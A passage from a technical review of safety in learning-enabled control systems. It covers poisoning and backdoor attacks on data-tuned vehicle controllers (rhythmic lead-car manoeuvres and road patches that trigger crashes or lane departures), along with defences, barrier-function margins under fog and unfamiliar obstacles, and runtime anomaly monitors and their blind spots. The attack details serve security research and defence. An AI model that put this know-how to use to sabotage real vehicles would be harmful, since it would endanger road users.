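The balanced pole from the earlier sections illustrates the principle. Its true growth factor is 1.2, and the clean controller has a gain of 0.9, which gives a loop factor of 0.3. Suppose that poisoned records lead the designer to a gain of 2.1 instead. The loop factor is then $1.2 - 2.1 = -0.9$, so the pole swings to the other side at every step, but each swing is smaller than the last and the loop is stable. The two controllers respond to a disturbance of size 0.1 as follows:

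| Disturbance | Deviation with the clean gain | Deviation with the poisoned gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push in one direction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Random direction at each step (typical deviation) | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Direction alternates at every step | 0.08 | 1.0 |

In a test with a steady draught, the poisoned controller looks better than the clean one. Random gusts make it fluctuate about twice as much as the clean one, but an engineer may not notice this without a clean controller for comparison. Only the alternating push reveals the problem, by making the deviation 13 times as large. In a plant with more states, the peak in the response can be narrower and lie at a frequency that rarely occurs in normal use.

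The backdoor also reduces the tolerance for model error. By the small-gain theorem, the clean loop stays stable for errors of up to 0.7, but the poisoned loop only for errors of up to 0.1, because an error of $-0.1$ brings its loop factor to $-1$. BADControl alters the data to maximize the loop's peak amplification, which designers of robust controllers try to keep low.

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a limited share of the recorded commands and readings by a limited amount. The attacker also knows the tuning method and has a model of the vehicle's dynamics, which the researchers fitted to test runs. During operation, the attacker can change only the vehicle's surroundings. The targets were a PID controller, tuned with the method that Russo and Proutiere had attacked, and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) computed directly from records.

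For the lane-keeping LQR, altering only 10 percent of the data entries by up to 0.1 percent of the largest recorded value raised the peak amplification from 1 to 2.5. Changes of up to 0.04 percent raised it to only 1.13. Altering every entry by up to 0.1 percent raised it to 5.

### Simulated cars and laboratory robots

Burbano and colleagues tested the backdoored controllers in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. In the cruise-control tests, the attacker's car drove in front, followed by an ordinary car with a clean controller and then by the victim. When the attacker sped up and slowed down in the right rhythm, the middle car copied the movement, and the victim reacted to it too late and too strongly. The victim was still speeding up when the middle car was already braking. The attacker's car was not involved in the resulting collision.

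The tests covered three speeds from 72 to 104 km/h and following distances of 15 and 20 metres. The paper's headline crash rate of 100 percent applies to attackers who accelerated and braked at up to 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared (the upper figure is about half the acceleration of gravity). When attackers stayed within 3 metres per second squared, the victim crashed in 33 percent of the PID tests and 78 percent of the LQR tests. Cars with controllers tuned on clean data never crashed.

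In the lane-keeping tests, patches on the road made the camera's estimate of the lane centre swing from side to side. With the PID controller, the 2.09-metre-wide car crossed the lane line by 62 percent of its width at the worst moment, or about 1.3 metres. With the LQR controller, it crossed by 43 percent, or 0.9 metres. The abstract describes the victim as steering "62% into the opposing lane", but the body of the paper mostly refers to another lane. The formula ignores the direction of the deviation, so the space beyond the line could equally be a lane in the same direction or the shoulder.

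The clean controllers' figure of 0 percent depends on the strength of the trigger. Burbano and colleagues set that strength so that a car with a clean controller would just touch the line, a drift of about 0.76 metres from the lane centre. A somewhat stronger trigger would have pushed the clean car over the line as well. The backdoor made the deviation 2.7 times as large with PID and 2.2 times as large with LQR, and those ratios describe its effect better than the contrast between 62 and 0 percent does.

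The attacker does not have to drive precisely. Moderate random errors in the manoeuvre did not change the number of crashes, and about 60 percent of the crashes still occurred with larger errors. The movement only had to contain enough of the right frequency. Ordinary stop-and-go traffic might therefore set off the backdoor by accident, but Burbano and colleagues did not test this.

They tested whether an existing search tool, Acero, would find the weakness. Acero searches for manoeuvres by another car that cause the vehicle under test to crash. In 30 runs on each backdoored cruise controller, which took more than 15 hours per controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At each moment, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to an immediate collision. The trigger requires the gap between the cars to widen, then close quickly, so Acero rejects the moves that lead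 to it.

The result shows that this kind of search can miss a resonance, but other tests are better suited to finding one. An engineer could make the lead car oscillate at increasing frequencies, one at a time, and measure how strongly the following car responds at each one. Calculating the loop's frequency response from a trustworthy model would also reveal the resonance. Both tests are standard practice in control engineering, but Burbano and colleagues do not report how their attack fares against either.

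The physical experiment used two small robotic vehicles driving at 1 metre per second in a laboratory. The lead vehicle varied its speed, and the follower ran the backdoored controller. When the lead vehicle's speed changed by up to 0.25 metres per second, the follower crashed in half the runs. With changes of 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second it crashed every time, while a clean controller never did. There were only a few runs of each kind, but they show that the effect can occur with real motors and sensors, and that the attacker's fitted model was accurate enough to produce it.

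### Regularisation

Sasahara tested regularisation, as did Burbano and colleagues. It adds a penalty to the design calculation to discourage overly sensitive solutions. In the LQR method, the software builds a controller from weighted combinations of recorded steps. The record contains more steps than necessary, so many combinations represent the same controller. These combinations all predict the same behaviour when the data are exact, but errors in the data make their predictions differ. The software then tends to choose the combination with the most favourable prediction, even when that prediction is favourable only because of the errors. The penalty pushes the software towards the combination that an ordinary least-squares fit would use.

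For each of the six plants, Sasahara chose changes to the data large enough to destabilise the loop every time when the penalty was weak, then made the penalty a hundred times stronger. The last column of the table gives the control cost of the robust design described below, relative to that of an ideal controller designed from an exact model of the plant.

| Plant | Largest change to the data | Attack success, weak penalty | Attack success, strong penalty | Cost of robust design for changes of this size |
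|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 0.1% | 100% | 30% | no controller found |
| Suspension | 0.01% | 100% | 0% | 5.6 times the ideal |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.1% | 100% | 5% | no controller found |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.001% | 100% | 0% | 3.2 times the ideal |
| Ball on a beam | 0.1% | 100% | 5% | 2.9 times the ideal |
| Three tanks | 1% | 100% | 30% | no controller found |

The strong penalty barely reduced normal performance. When Sasahara added small random errors to the data, the regularised controllers had costs within about 1 percent of the ideal. For the pendulum, a very weak penalty produced a controller with 6.2 times the ideal cost, so stronger regularisation improved the controller.

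But regularisation does not guarantee protection against an attack of a given size. Sasahara's main attack experiments already used a penalty at least as strong as any in the table, and changes of roughly 0.1 to 1 percent still often succeeded in most of the plants. The penalty does force the attacker to alter the data more, which also makes the alterations easier to notice.

Regularisation was less reliable against the backdoor. Burbano and colleagues measured the peak amplification of four poisoned controllers. Regularisation reduced the peak from 2.5 to 1.5 for the lane-keeping PID controller and from 1.5 to 1.1 for the cruise-control PID controller, and it removed the peak from the lane-keeping LQR controller. It did not reduce the highest peak, which was 5.2 for the cruise-control LQR controller.

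In PID tuning, the penalty applies to the three gains themselves, so a strong penalty pushes them towards zero. A controller with zero gains avoids amplifying disturbances only because it takes no action, and Burbano and colleagues do not report how much tracking performance their PID controllers lost. In LQR design, a strong penalty instead leads to the controller that suits a least-squares model of the data. That controller can still have a sharp peak if the poisoned data produce a harmful model.

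The peak values are also the best that Burbano and colleagues obtained over a wide range of penalty weights. A designer who could not measure the peak on a trustworthy model would not know which weight to choose.

### Designing for every record within a limit

The second defence in both papers is robust design, which builds on the test of Kaminaga and Sasahara. The designer assumes that no recorded number is wrong by more than a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, and looks for one controller that works for every plant consistent with the data. Infinitely many plants meet this description, but a theorem called the matrix S-lemma turns the requirement into a single condition.

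Sasahara requires the controller to keep every such plant stable. Burbano and colleagues also require the peak amplification to stay below a chosen value, since a stable loop can contain a backdoor. In their simulations of the cruise-control LQR, the protected controller trained on poisoned data responded almost like the clean controller at all frequencies, and the attacker could not make it crash in several attempts. The paper gives no figure for how much the protection reduces normal performance.

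Sasahara's results show that the guarantee can raise the control cost substantially. When the limit was one millionth of the largest recorded value, the increase was at most 20 percent, and 5 percent or less in five of the six plants. At the attack sizes in the table, the software found robust controllers for three plants, at 2.9 to 5.6 times the ideal cost, and none for the other three. When the software finds no controller, the designer at least knows there is a problem and can collect better data or accept a smaller limit.

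Part of the difficulty arises because the method makes the problem solvable by replacing the limit on each number with a looser limit on the alterations as a whole. For the three tanks, the looser limit would let an attacker change one number by about ten times $\varepsilon$ if the others stayed the same. The controller therefore has to withstand attacks that the original limit rules out. A more exact method might find controllers where this one fails, and might lose less performance.

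A different problem arises if the attacker exceeds the assumed limit. Suppose the pole's designer assumes that poisoning can move the estimate of the growth factor by at most 0.3, and sets the gain equal to the estimate. The loop factor should then lie between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, so no disturbance should be amplified by more than a factor of 1.43. If the attacker moves the estimate from 1.2 to 2.1, the real loop factor is $-0.9$ and disturbances can be amplified by a factor of 10. If the estimate moves beyond 2.2, the loop is unstable. The design software still calculates 1.43 in both cases, because it uses the poisoned record and the assumed limit.

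Neither paper reports how its robust controllers behave when the poisoning exceeds $\varepsilon$. In the pole example the harm grows gradually at first, but a design that trades spare stability for better performance could fail sooner. The choice of $\varepsilon$ is therefore critical. Shinohara and colleagues don't need a limit on the poisoning because they protect some of the records.

### From test rigs to production vehicles

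Sasahara and Anand simulated linear plants with few states and used short, noise-free data records. Real tuning data contain sensor noise and the effects of gear changes and slopes. Noise could hide a small alteration from the designer, but it would also make its effect harder for the attacker to predict. These experiments don't show whether noise would help or hinder the attacker overall.

The experiments also assume that the attacker knows a great deal. For BADControl, an attacker might realistically obtain a model of the vehicle by buying the same car and recording test drives. Finding out how the manufacturer tunes its controllers and gaining access to the right records would be harder. Sasahara's test with an invented record relaxes only one of these assumptions, because the attacker still knows the plant's dynamics exactly. The test does not show how much an approximate model would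 weaken the attack.

Burbano and colleagues point out that their simulated victims cannot take evasive action and have no anomaly detection. A car with a separate emergency braking system might avoid some of the crashes or make them less severe. In the one collision the paper describes in detail, the victim was travelling about 19 km/h faster than the car it hit. An attentive driver might also have taken over during the seconds of odd behaviour before the crash.

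It is also unclear how many manufacturers would install gains computed from fleet data without inspecting them. A PID controller has only three gains, and an engineer who knows their usual range might notice an unusual value. Burbano and colleagues limited the changes to the data and kept the loop stable, but they did not ask engineers to review the resulting gains. They have begun sharing their findings with carmakers, developers of self-driving software and regulators, and they recommend stronger checks on where tuning data come from.

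## Experiments that change the operating environment

A perception network can be accurate on every image from a dry test track and still misjudge distances in fog, even if nobody has tampered with its data. To study this, researchers train a learned component under one set of conditions, leave it unchanged, then alter the weather, the obstacles or the way the vehicle moves. Most of this work takes place in simulators. Much of it also tests controllers that widen their error margins when their surroundings appear to differ from the training conditions or their predictions turn out wrong. Control barrier functions are a common way to build in such a margin.

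### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a number $h$ that describes how far the plant is from danger. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Before the plant carries out a command, a safety filter uses the model to predict the next value of $h$. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the filter's condition as

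$$h(\hat x_{k+1}) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),$$

where $\hat x_{k+1}$ is the predicted next state, $c$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the proposed command fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that passes.

Suppose a robot is driving towards the edge of a platform, and $h$ is its distance from the edge in metres. The command $u$ is the distance to move in one step, so the model predicts that $h$ will fall by $u$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the condition becomes $u \le 0.2h - c$. Without a margin, the robot may move 1 metre when it is 5 metres from the edge and 20 centimetres when it is 1 metre away, so it slows down as it approaches. A margin of $c = 0.1$ makes it stop half a metre from the edge.

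The safety proof assumes that the robot never moves more than 0.1 metres further than predicted. Its real distance after a step is then at least the predicted distance minus 0.1 metres. The condition keeps this minimum at or above 0.8 times the distance before the step, so a robot that starts on the platform stays there.

If the platform is wet and the robot slides 0.2 metres further than predicted at every step, its distance from the edge follows $h_{k+1} = 0.8\,h_k - 0.1$. From half a metre, the distance shrinks to 0.3, 0.14 and 0.01 metres, and at the fourth step the robot goes over the edge. The filter commands it to reverse on that step, but not far enough. In an experiment in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a robot whose controller had no such margin fell from a platform after 24 seconds and tipped over.

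Smaller excursions do less harm. If the edge were only a painted line and the robot slid 0.12 metres per step, it would settle 0.1 metres beyond the line. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same pattern for a broader class of barrier functions. When the error exceeds the tolerated level, the region that contains the state grows, and the designer's parameters determine how fast.

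A wider margin would protect the robot on the wet platform, but it would also make the robot stop farther from the edge, at 1.5 metres with $c = 0.3$. If the robot is already 1 metre from the edge when the margin widens, the condition requires it to reverse by at least 0.1 metres per step. If it cannot reverse, no command satisfies the condition.

### Unfamiliar obstacles and fog

When the error is in the perception system, the filter has to work with an estimated state $\hat x$. Dean and colleagues' version of the condition allows for a fixed limit on the perception error. Yun and Azizan (2026), in *ATOM-CBF*, make this limit adjustable. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

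$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \varepsilon(y)\,\big(L_1 + L_2\|u\|\big) \ge -\kappa\,h(\hat x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the predicted rate of change of $h$, and the constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ describe how strongly an error in the state can affect the condition. The margin $\varepsilon(y)$ depends on the current sensor reading $y$. It is the product of an uncertainty score, which should be high for readings unlike the training data, and a fixed ratio. The ratio comes from the calibration data and reflects the largest errors there relative to the score.

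Yun and Azizan tried two scores. The first uses a deep ensemble of five networks trained from different starting points and measures how much they disagree. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and compares its sensitivity on a new reading with its sensitivity on the training data.

One of the plants was a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner. Its network had learned to locate round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 metres. In the test, the obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

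| Filter | Obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No margin | unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adjustable margin, SCOD | unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adjustable margin, ensemble | unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The other plant was a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. Its network had learned from high-contrast images of a sphere, and the test used a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. The ordinary controller was set to steer the robot at the obstacle, so only the filter could prevent a crash. Without a margin, the collision rate rose from 2 percent in familiar conditions to 97 percent in the fog. Neither version with an adjustable margin collided in 100 trials. Because the light and the obstacle's shape changed together, the result does not show how much of the increase in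 collisions was due to the fog.

The comparison filter had no margin in either experiment, so the results show that a margin helps, but not that it has to be adjustable. A wide enough fixed margin might also have prevented the collisions, though it would have caused unnecessary caution around familiar obstacles.

The two scores led to very different behaviour because they rose by different amounts. For the racing car, the published calibration figures imply an average margin of about 0.2 with either score. Around unfamiliar obstacles, the SCOD score was about 2.5 times as high, giving a margin of roughly 0.4, while the ensemble's was often ten times as high or more, giving a margin of roughly 2. In this experiment, $h$ is the angle by which the car's heading misses the obstacle. With the published constants, standing still satisfies the condition only if $h$ is at least as large as the margin.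 A margin of 2 radians means the car must already point about 115 degrees away from the obstacle's edge. A car heading for a goal behind the obstacle rarely does, which probably explains why it so often got stuck.

Yun and Azizan do not prove that their filter is safe in unfamiliar conditions. With SCOD, the true distance lay within its calibrated interval at only 21 percent of the time steps, and the true heading at 54 percent, yet the car never collided. The filter treats every obstacle as a circle enclosing it and uses worst-case constants. These conservative choices may have made up for the narrow intervals, but they might not be enough for another vehicle.

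The calibration data also contained readings with a low uncertainty score but a large error. These make the ratio very large, so Yun and Azizan discarded every reading whose score was more than one standard deviation from the average, about 15 percent of the racing car's data. When they kept nearly all the readings, the ratio for distance more than doubled and the share of cars that reached the goal fell from 96 to 28 percent. Discarding the readings makes the filter usable, but it also removes evidence that the network can be wrong when its score is low. During operation, the filter would give such a reading a narrow margin.

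Both scores separated unfamiliar scans from familiar ones very well. Given one of each, SCOD scored the unfamiliar scan higher about 96 percent of the time, and the ensemble did so more than 99 percent of the time. But this does not show that either score is proportional to the error, because a strange-looking obstacle may be easy to locate and an ordinary-looking one may be hard.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

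*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* tests a different remedy in the driving simulator CARLA. A car follows another vehicle, and camera-based networks estimate its distance from that vehicle and from the lane centre. Three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather make 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true positions, the car was safe in every scenario. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the 45 with fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the vehicle in front.

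The remedy adds a second network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from 20 kinds of weather. For each estimate, this network produces a set of states that could have led to it, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if the estimated gap is 30 metres but gaps from 22 to 35 metres are plausible, the car brakes as if the gap were 22 metres. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and these trips took 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect perception.

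The paper proves that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one. On the test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, and the paper attributes all 12 remaining failures to moments when the set did not.

The condition on commands is reasonable for braking, since braking that is hard enough for a gap of 22 metres is also hard enough for one of 30. It is more doubtful for steering, because if the set contains positions on both sides of the lane centre, a command that keeps a car near the left edge in its lane could push a car near the right edge out of it.

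The correction's failures varied with the steering controller and the bend as well as the weather. All three controllers used the same perception system, but nine of the 12 failures involved one controller, three involved another and none involved the third. Seven of the 12 occurred on the left-hand bend. The second-heaviest setting for fog and rain produced one failure, while the next milder setting produced four. A likely reason is that each controller steers the car through different positions, so the networks receive different images. An engineer who tests one controller in the worst weather could therefore miss failures that occur with another controller in milder weather.

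### Adjusting the margin after mistakes

An uncertainty score can change the margin immediately, but the score may be wrong. Another approach adjusts the margin according to the errors the controller has actually made. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use a safety filter with a network that estimates from images how safe a proposed action is. If the estimate is too low, the filter hands control to a learned safe policy, a controller trained to avoid danger.

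After each step, the filter calculates an updated safety value from the next image and compares it with its prediction. It counts a miss if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin. The margin itself is a quantile of past errors, chosen so that a share $\alpha_k$ of them is larger. In the experiment with a simulated car, this share changed according to

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + 0.05\,(0.2 - m_k),$$

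where $m_k$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and 0.2 is the target miss rate. A miss lowers the share by 0.04, and a correct bound raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row reduce it to zero. The margin then becomes infinite, and the safe policy takes over until enough steps have passed without a miss.

The car had learned to drive at constant speed with exact steering. In the test, random disturbances changed its speed, its steering or both by up to 100 percent at every step. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

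| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive margin | Handovers, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 / 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 / 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 / 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 / 25.7 |

"Handovers" are steps taken under the safe policy. The adaptive filter was safer in every row, but it also intervened more often, so a stricter fixed threshold might have achieved some of the improvement.

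A harder driving task gives better evidence for adaptation. In that task, the fixed filter had 140 unsafe steps in 1,000 and handed over control for 435. The adaptive filter, with a target miss rate of 40 percent, had 44 unsafe steps and handed over control for 416. With either filter, the car reached only slightly more than one goal per run on average, compared with nearly six without one.

In these results, a step counts as unsafe when the network's own safety value is too low, whether or not the car hits anything. The feedback also comes from that network. If fog makes the network overestimate the distance to an obstacle in two consecutive images, the two values may agree, so the filter would record no miss and could keep its margin narrow until the car hits the obstacle.

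Huriot and colleagues prove that the miss rate does not exceed the target in the long run, but the misses may all fall in the one stretch of road where the weather is bad. A journey with 500 correct bounds followed by 100 consecutive misses has a miss rate of 17 percent, which meets a target of 20 percent. The proof also does not show that the learned safe policy is safe.

The controller designed by Trakas and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting with a wide margin that the engineer already knows to be safe and narrowing it only when measurements justify it. For each narrower candidate, the program keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. In their illustration, the score grows by 5 percent at each step where the error stays within the candidate margin and falls by 45 percent at each step where it does not, so one exceedance cancels about 12 good steps. The program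 certifies the candidate once the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances.

If the error has at least a 10 percent chance of exceeding a candidate margin at every step, the test guarantees that the program has at most a 5 percent chance of ever certifying that margin. This holds however often the program checks the score, and even if the controller's actions change the errors.

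But a certificate is based on past conditions. A robot could be certified on a dry floor and then drive onto a wet one. Trakas and colleagues therefore need a limit on how much the risk can rise after certification, and they cannot get that limit from the dry-floor data. They also assume that the wide starting margin is safe everywhere and always leaves at least one permitted command.

The program measures each error only after the command has taken effect. This works if the vehicle can measure its real position after each step. If a car gets its position only from its camera, the program may never be able to measure the camera's error.

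Delays matter even when the feedback is accurate. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram drone around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. Unlike in the other experiments, the learned model changed during the flight. The controller issued 100 commands a second, while the margin changed 10 times a second and the model only twice, so up to 50 commands after a gust could depend on the old model. Pan and colleagues attribute safety violations in an earlier adaptive method to training delays, and they use the margin to cover the error between updates.

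The margin gives recent errors more weight than old ones, but the weights cannot fall too quickly with age. For a 90 percent target, each error must have more than 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. Otherwise, too little data remains and the formula returns an infinite margin. The safety guarantee also assumes that the dynamics and the drone's path change smoothly, which may not be true in a sudden gust.

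### When the margin is too wide

Two simulations in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* compare a fixed margin, calibrated once, with one that is updated repeatedly, and the two simulations gave different results. In the maze discussed earlier, a disturbance near each obstacle turned the robot's motion by up to 32 degrees. The robot collided in 73.8 percent of runs without a margin and in none with the fixed margin. The repeatedly updated margin was only about 6 percent wider than the fixed one.

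In the other simulation, a drone had to fly through a corridor between columns, and the fixed margin was too wide. The drone got stuck at places that the barrier condition did not allow it to pass. The stopping and starting also increased the model error, because the model left out damping effects that matter when the speed changes sharply. With the updated margin, which settled at a lower value, the drone passed through the corridor safely.

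Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. One common solution is a slack variable, which lets the software violate the condition but adds a large penalty to its calculation when it does. The software can then always find a command, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the command may no longer be safe. Yun and Azizan used a slack variable in both of their experiments, so their filter could go below the calculated margin when it found no alternative.

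A learned safe policy can also be unreliable if it takes control in unfamiliar conditions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) ran 50 trials per setting and found that more cautious switching did not consistently reduce safety violations. The number of trials was small, but the paper also suggests that switching early took the vehicle into states that were rare in the training data, where the safe policy sometimes behaved dangerously.

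*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead switches to a backup controller that keeps the plant inside a smaller safe region. The paper assumes that this controller works for every plant within the stated uncertainty and never needs more force than the actuators can supply. If the environment changes by more than that uncertainty covers, the backup controller is not guaranteed to work either.

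## Detecting that the margin has been exceeded

A controller can react to an excursion only if the running system shows signs of one. A *monitor* is a program that looks for these signs while the plant operates, whereas the anomaly tests for poisoned records examine stored data. A monitor can compare measurements with predictions, check for unfamiliar inputs, or test individual assumptions of the safety proof. It cannot measure the model error itself, because that would require knowing exactly how the plant behaves.

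### Residual tests

Sensors are noisy, so residuals (the differences between measurements and the model's predictions) are rarely zero, and the monitor needs a rule for when they are too large. The chi-squared test compares them with their normal size. At each step it calculates

$$z_k = r_k^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ lists the sensors' residuals and $\Sigma$ describes how large and how correlated they normally are. It raises an alarm if $z_k$ exceeds a threshold. For a single sensor, $z_k$ is simply the squared residual divided by its normal variance.

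*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives the alarm threshold from the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. The formula assumes that residuals in normal operation are independent and follow a bell curve, but it does not depend on the plant's dynamics, according to *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). With two sensors, a false-alarm rate of $A$ per step requires a threshold of $-2\ln A$. A rate of 1 percent gives a threshold of 9.2 and, at ten steps a second, an average of one false alarm every ten seconds. Reducing that to one an hour requires a threshold of 21. An isolated error in one sensor must then reach about 4.6 standard deviations to set off the alarm, compared with about 3 at the 1 percent rate.

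The chi-squared test looks at each step separately, so it tends to miss errors that are small but persistent. The cumulative-sum test adds residuals up over time:

$$S(k+1) = \max\big(0,\; S(k) + |r(k)| - b\big).$$

Each step subtracts the bias $b$ from the sum, so the sum stays near zero when residuals are ordinary, but climbs until it passes the alarm threshold when residuals stay above $b$. Murguia and Ruths sum $z_k$ instead of $|r(k)|$. In normal operation, the average of $z_k$ equals the number of sensors, and the bias must be larger than that. Otherwise the sum drifts upward even in normal operation and eventually triggers a false alarm, however high the threshold.

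### Alarm times for the balanced pole

In the balanced-pole example, a model error of 0.8 makes deviations grow by 10 percent a step. The model predicts $0.3x$ for the next state, the plant moves to $1.1x$, and the residual is $0.8x$. Let the pole start at 0.5, the edge of the region that the design guarantees, with no disturbance and an alarm when the sum exceeds 1:

| Step | Deviation | Sum with $b = 0.35$ | Sum with $b = 0.2$ |
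|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.06 (alarm) |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.99 | |
| 7 | 0.97 | 1.34 (alarm) | |

The bias of 0.35 is the largest residual that the design permits, since an error of 0.5 at a deviation of 0.5 contributes 0.25 and the disturbance contributes 0.1, so nothing within the design's assumptions can set off the alarm. But when the alarm goes off at step 7, the pole is almost twice as far out as the guarantee allows.

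Lowering the bias to 0.2 brings the alarm forward to step 4 but also makes false alarms possible. If the model error is 0.5 and a steady draught pushes with the full 0.1, the pole stays at 0.5, as the proof allows. Every residual is then 0.35, so the sum grows by 0.15 a step and the alarm sounds at step 7, even though every assumption holds.

A simpler rule, which raises an alarm at the first residual above 0.35, would have responded at step 1, where the residual is 0.4. That rule is better if disturbances never exceed 0.1. On a real machine, though, a single gust of 0.5 would trigger the alarm. The same gust would add only 0.15 to the cumulative sum, and that increase would disappear at the next step.

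All these tests are slow when the pole starts near upright. From a deviation of 0.1, the cumulative sum with a bias of 0.35 stays at zero for 16 steps and triggers the alarm at step 23, when the pole is at 0.90. The loop was unstable from the beginning, but the model error has little effect while the state is small. A milder excursion may never trigger an alarm. For example, with a model error of 0.6 and random disturbances of 0.1 in either direction, the typical residual is 0.17, about half the bias.

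### Other excursions that residuals miss

A prediction usually starts from earlier measurements, so a slowly growing sensor error can shift the prediction too. If the lane-keeping camera's estimate jumps by 60 centimetres, the residual is 60 centimetres. If the estimate drifts by one centimetre a step, the error reaches 60 centimetres in six seconds, but each residual is only about one centimetre, which may be less than the normal noise.

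Detection also depends on the choice of statistic. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, lists six detection rules that summarise the residuals differently, for instance by taking a moving average or by comparing their distribution with their usual distribution. *Trivium* (2026) tested two statistics on a data stream whose residuals became more variable while their average stayed the same. A cumulative sum of squared residuals detected the change in every run, while a test of the average residual raised alarms no more often than before the change.

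Poisoned records can also weaken the chi-squared test, because engineers estimate the normal size of the residuals from data. If an attacker makes the residuals' standard deviation look twice as large in the records, each genuine residual adds only a quarter as much to the test statistic.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Residual tests need a prediction of the measurement, which engineers seldom have for a camera image. They can instead train a program to score how much the current image differs from the training images. The two scores that Yun and Azizan used to widen their safety margin are of this kind. Such a score can rise on the first foggy image, before a misjudged distance affects the car's motion.

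The score measures how unfamiliar an input is, but the safety proof is about the model's error. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an unusual image of a stop sign. The score may be high, but nobody can say how much that weakens a guarantee against collisions, because the network might still read the sign correctly, and the car might stop in time even if it did not.

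The more dangerous mistake is a low score for an input that the network misreads, as with some of the readings in Yun and Azizan's calibration data. Changes in the plant may not show up in the images, because the camera records the same road when the car has worn brakes or a heavy load. In the cruise-control attack by Burbano and colleagues, each camera frame would show an ordinary car ahead, and only the rhythm of its movement is unusual. If an attacker has put examples of a visual trigger into the training images, a score based on those images would probably be low for inputs that contain the trigger.

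### Checks of named assumptions

A monitor can also check the particular conditions that the proof depends on. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work this out for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and has to avoid obstacles. The proof that it succeeds assumes, among other things, that:

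- the vehicle is in one of the states that the proof covers;
- it responds to commands as the model predicts, within a fixed error;
- its measured distance to an obstacle has a bounded error;
- its measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline have bounded errors;
- it does not overlook obstacles;
- it does not report obstacles that are not there.

Some of these assumptions matter only at certain moments. When the sonar detects no obstacle, the danger is that it has missed one, and the accuracy of the obstacle distance is irrelevant. The designer expresses these relationships as a logical formula so the monitor ignores violations that cannot currently affect safety.

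Most of the assumptions refer to true distances, which the vehicle cannot observe. The monitor therefore estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates into an overall confidence. Low confidence means that the proof may no longer rule out a collision, not that one is coming.

In a 2021 paper, Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on an underwater vehicle and on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Each system had two assumptions, each with its own monitor. They scored a monitor by the probability that it gives a safe case more confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the car, one monitor scored 0.99 at recognising whether its own assumption held but only 0.70 at predicting safety. Multiplying the two monitors' confidences raised the safety score to 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the better single monitor scored 0.80,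 the product scored 0.82, and a method that learned from data how the two monitors behave together scored 0.92.

The combined monitors sometimes overstated the chance of safety. When the researchers grouped the product's outputs by confidence level, the overstatement in the worst group was about 18 percentage points for both systems. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but made the monitor greatly underestimate the chance of safety on average.

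This method cannot detect the failure of an assumption that nobody listed. It also needs some independent evidence about each assumption. If one sonar supplies both the distance and the only means of checking it, the monitor has little evidence for judging whether the distance is accurate.

### Betting against a safety certificate

Many safety proofs for plants with random disturbances depend on a *certificate*, a number calculated from the state that must fall, or at least not rise, on average at each step. This is hard to check during operation because the requirement applies to the average, so a single rise may be chance. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, turn the check into a betting game, similar to the evidence score that Trakas and colleagues use to certify narrower margins.

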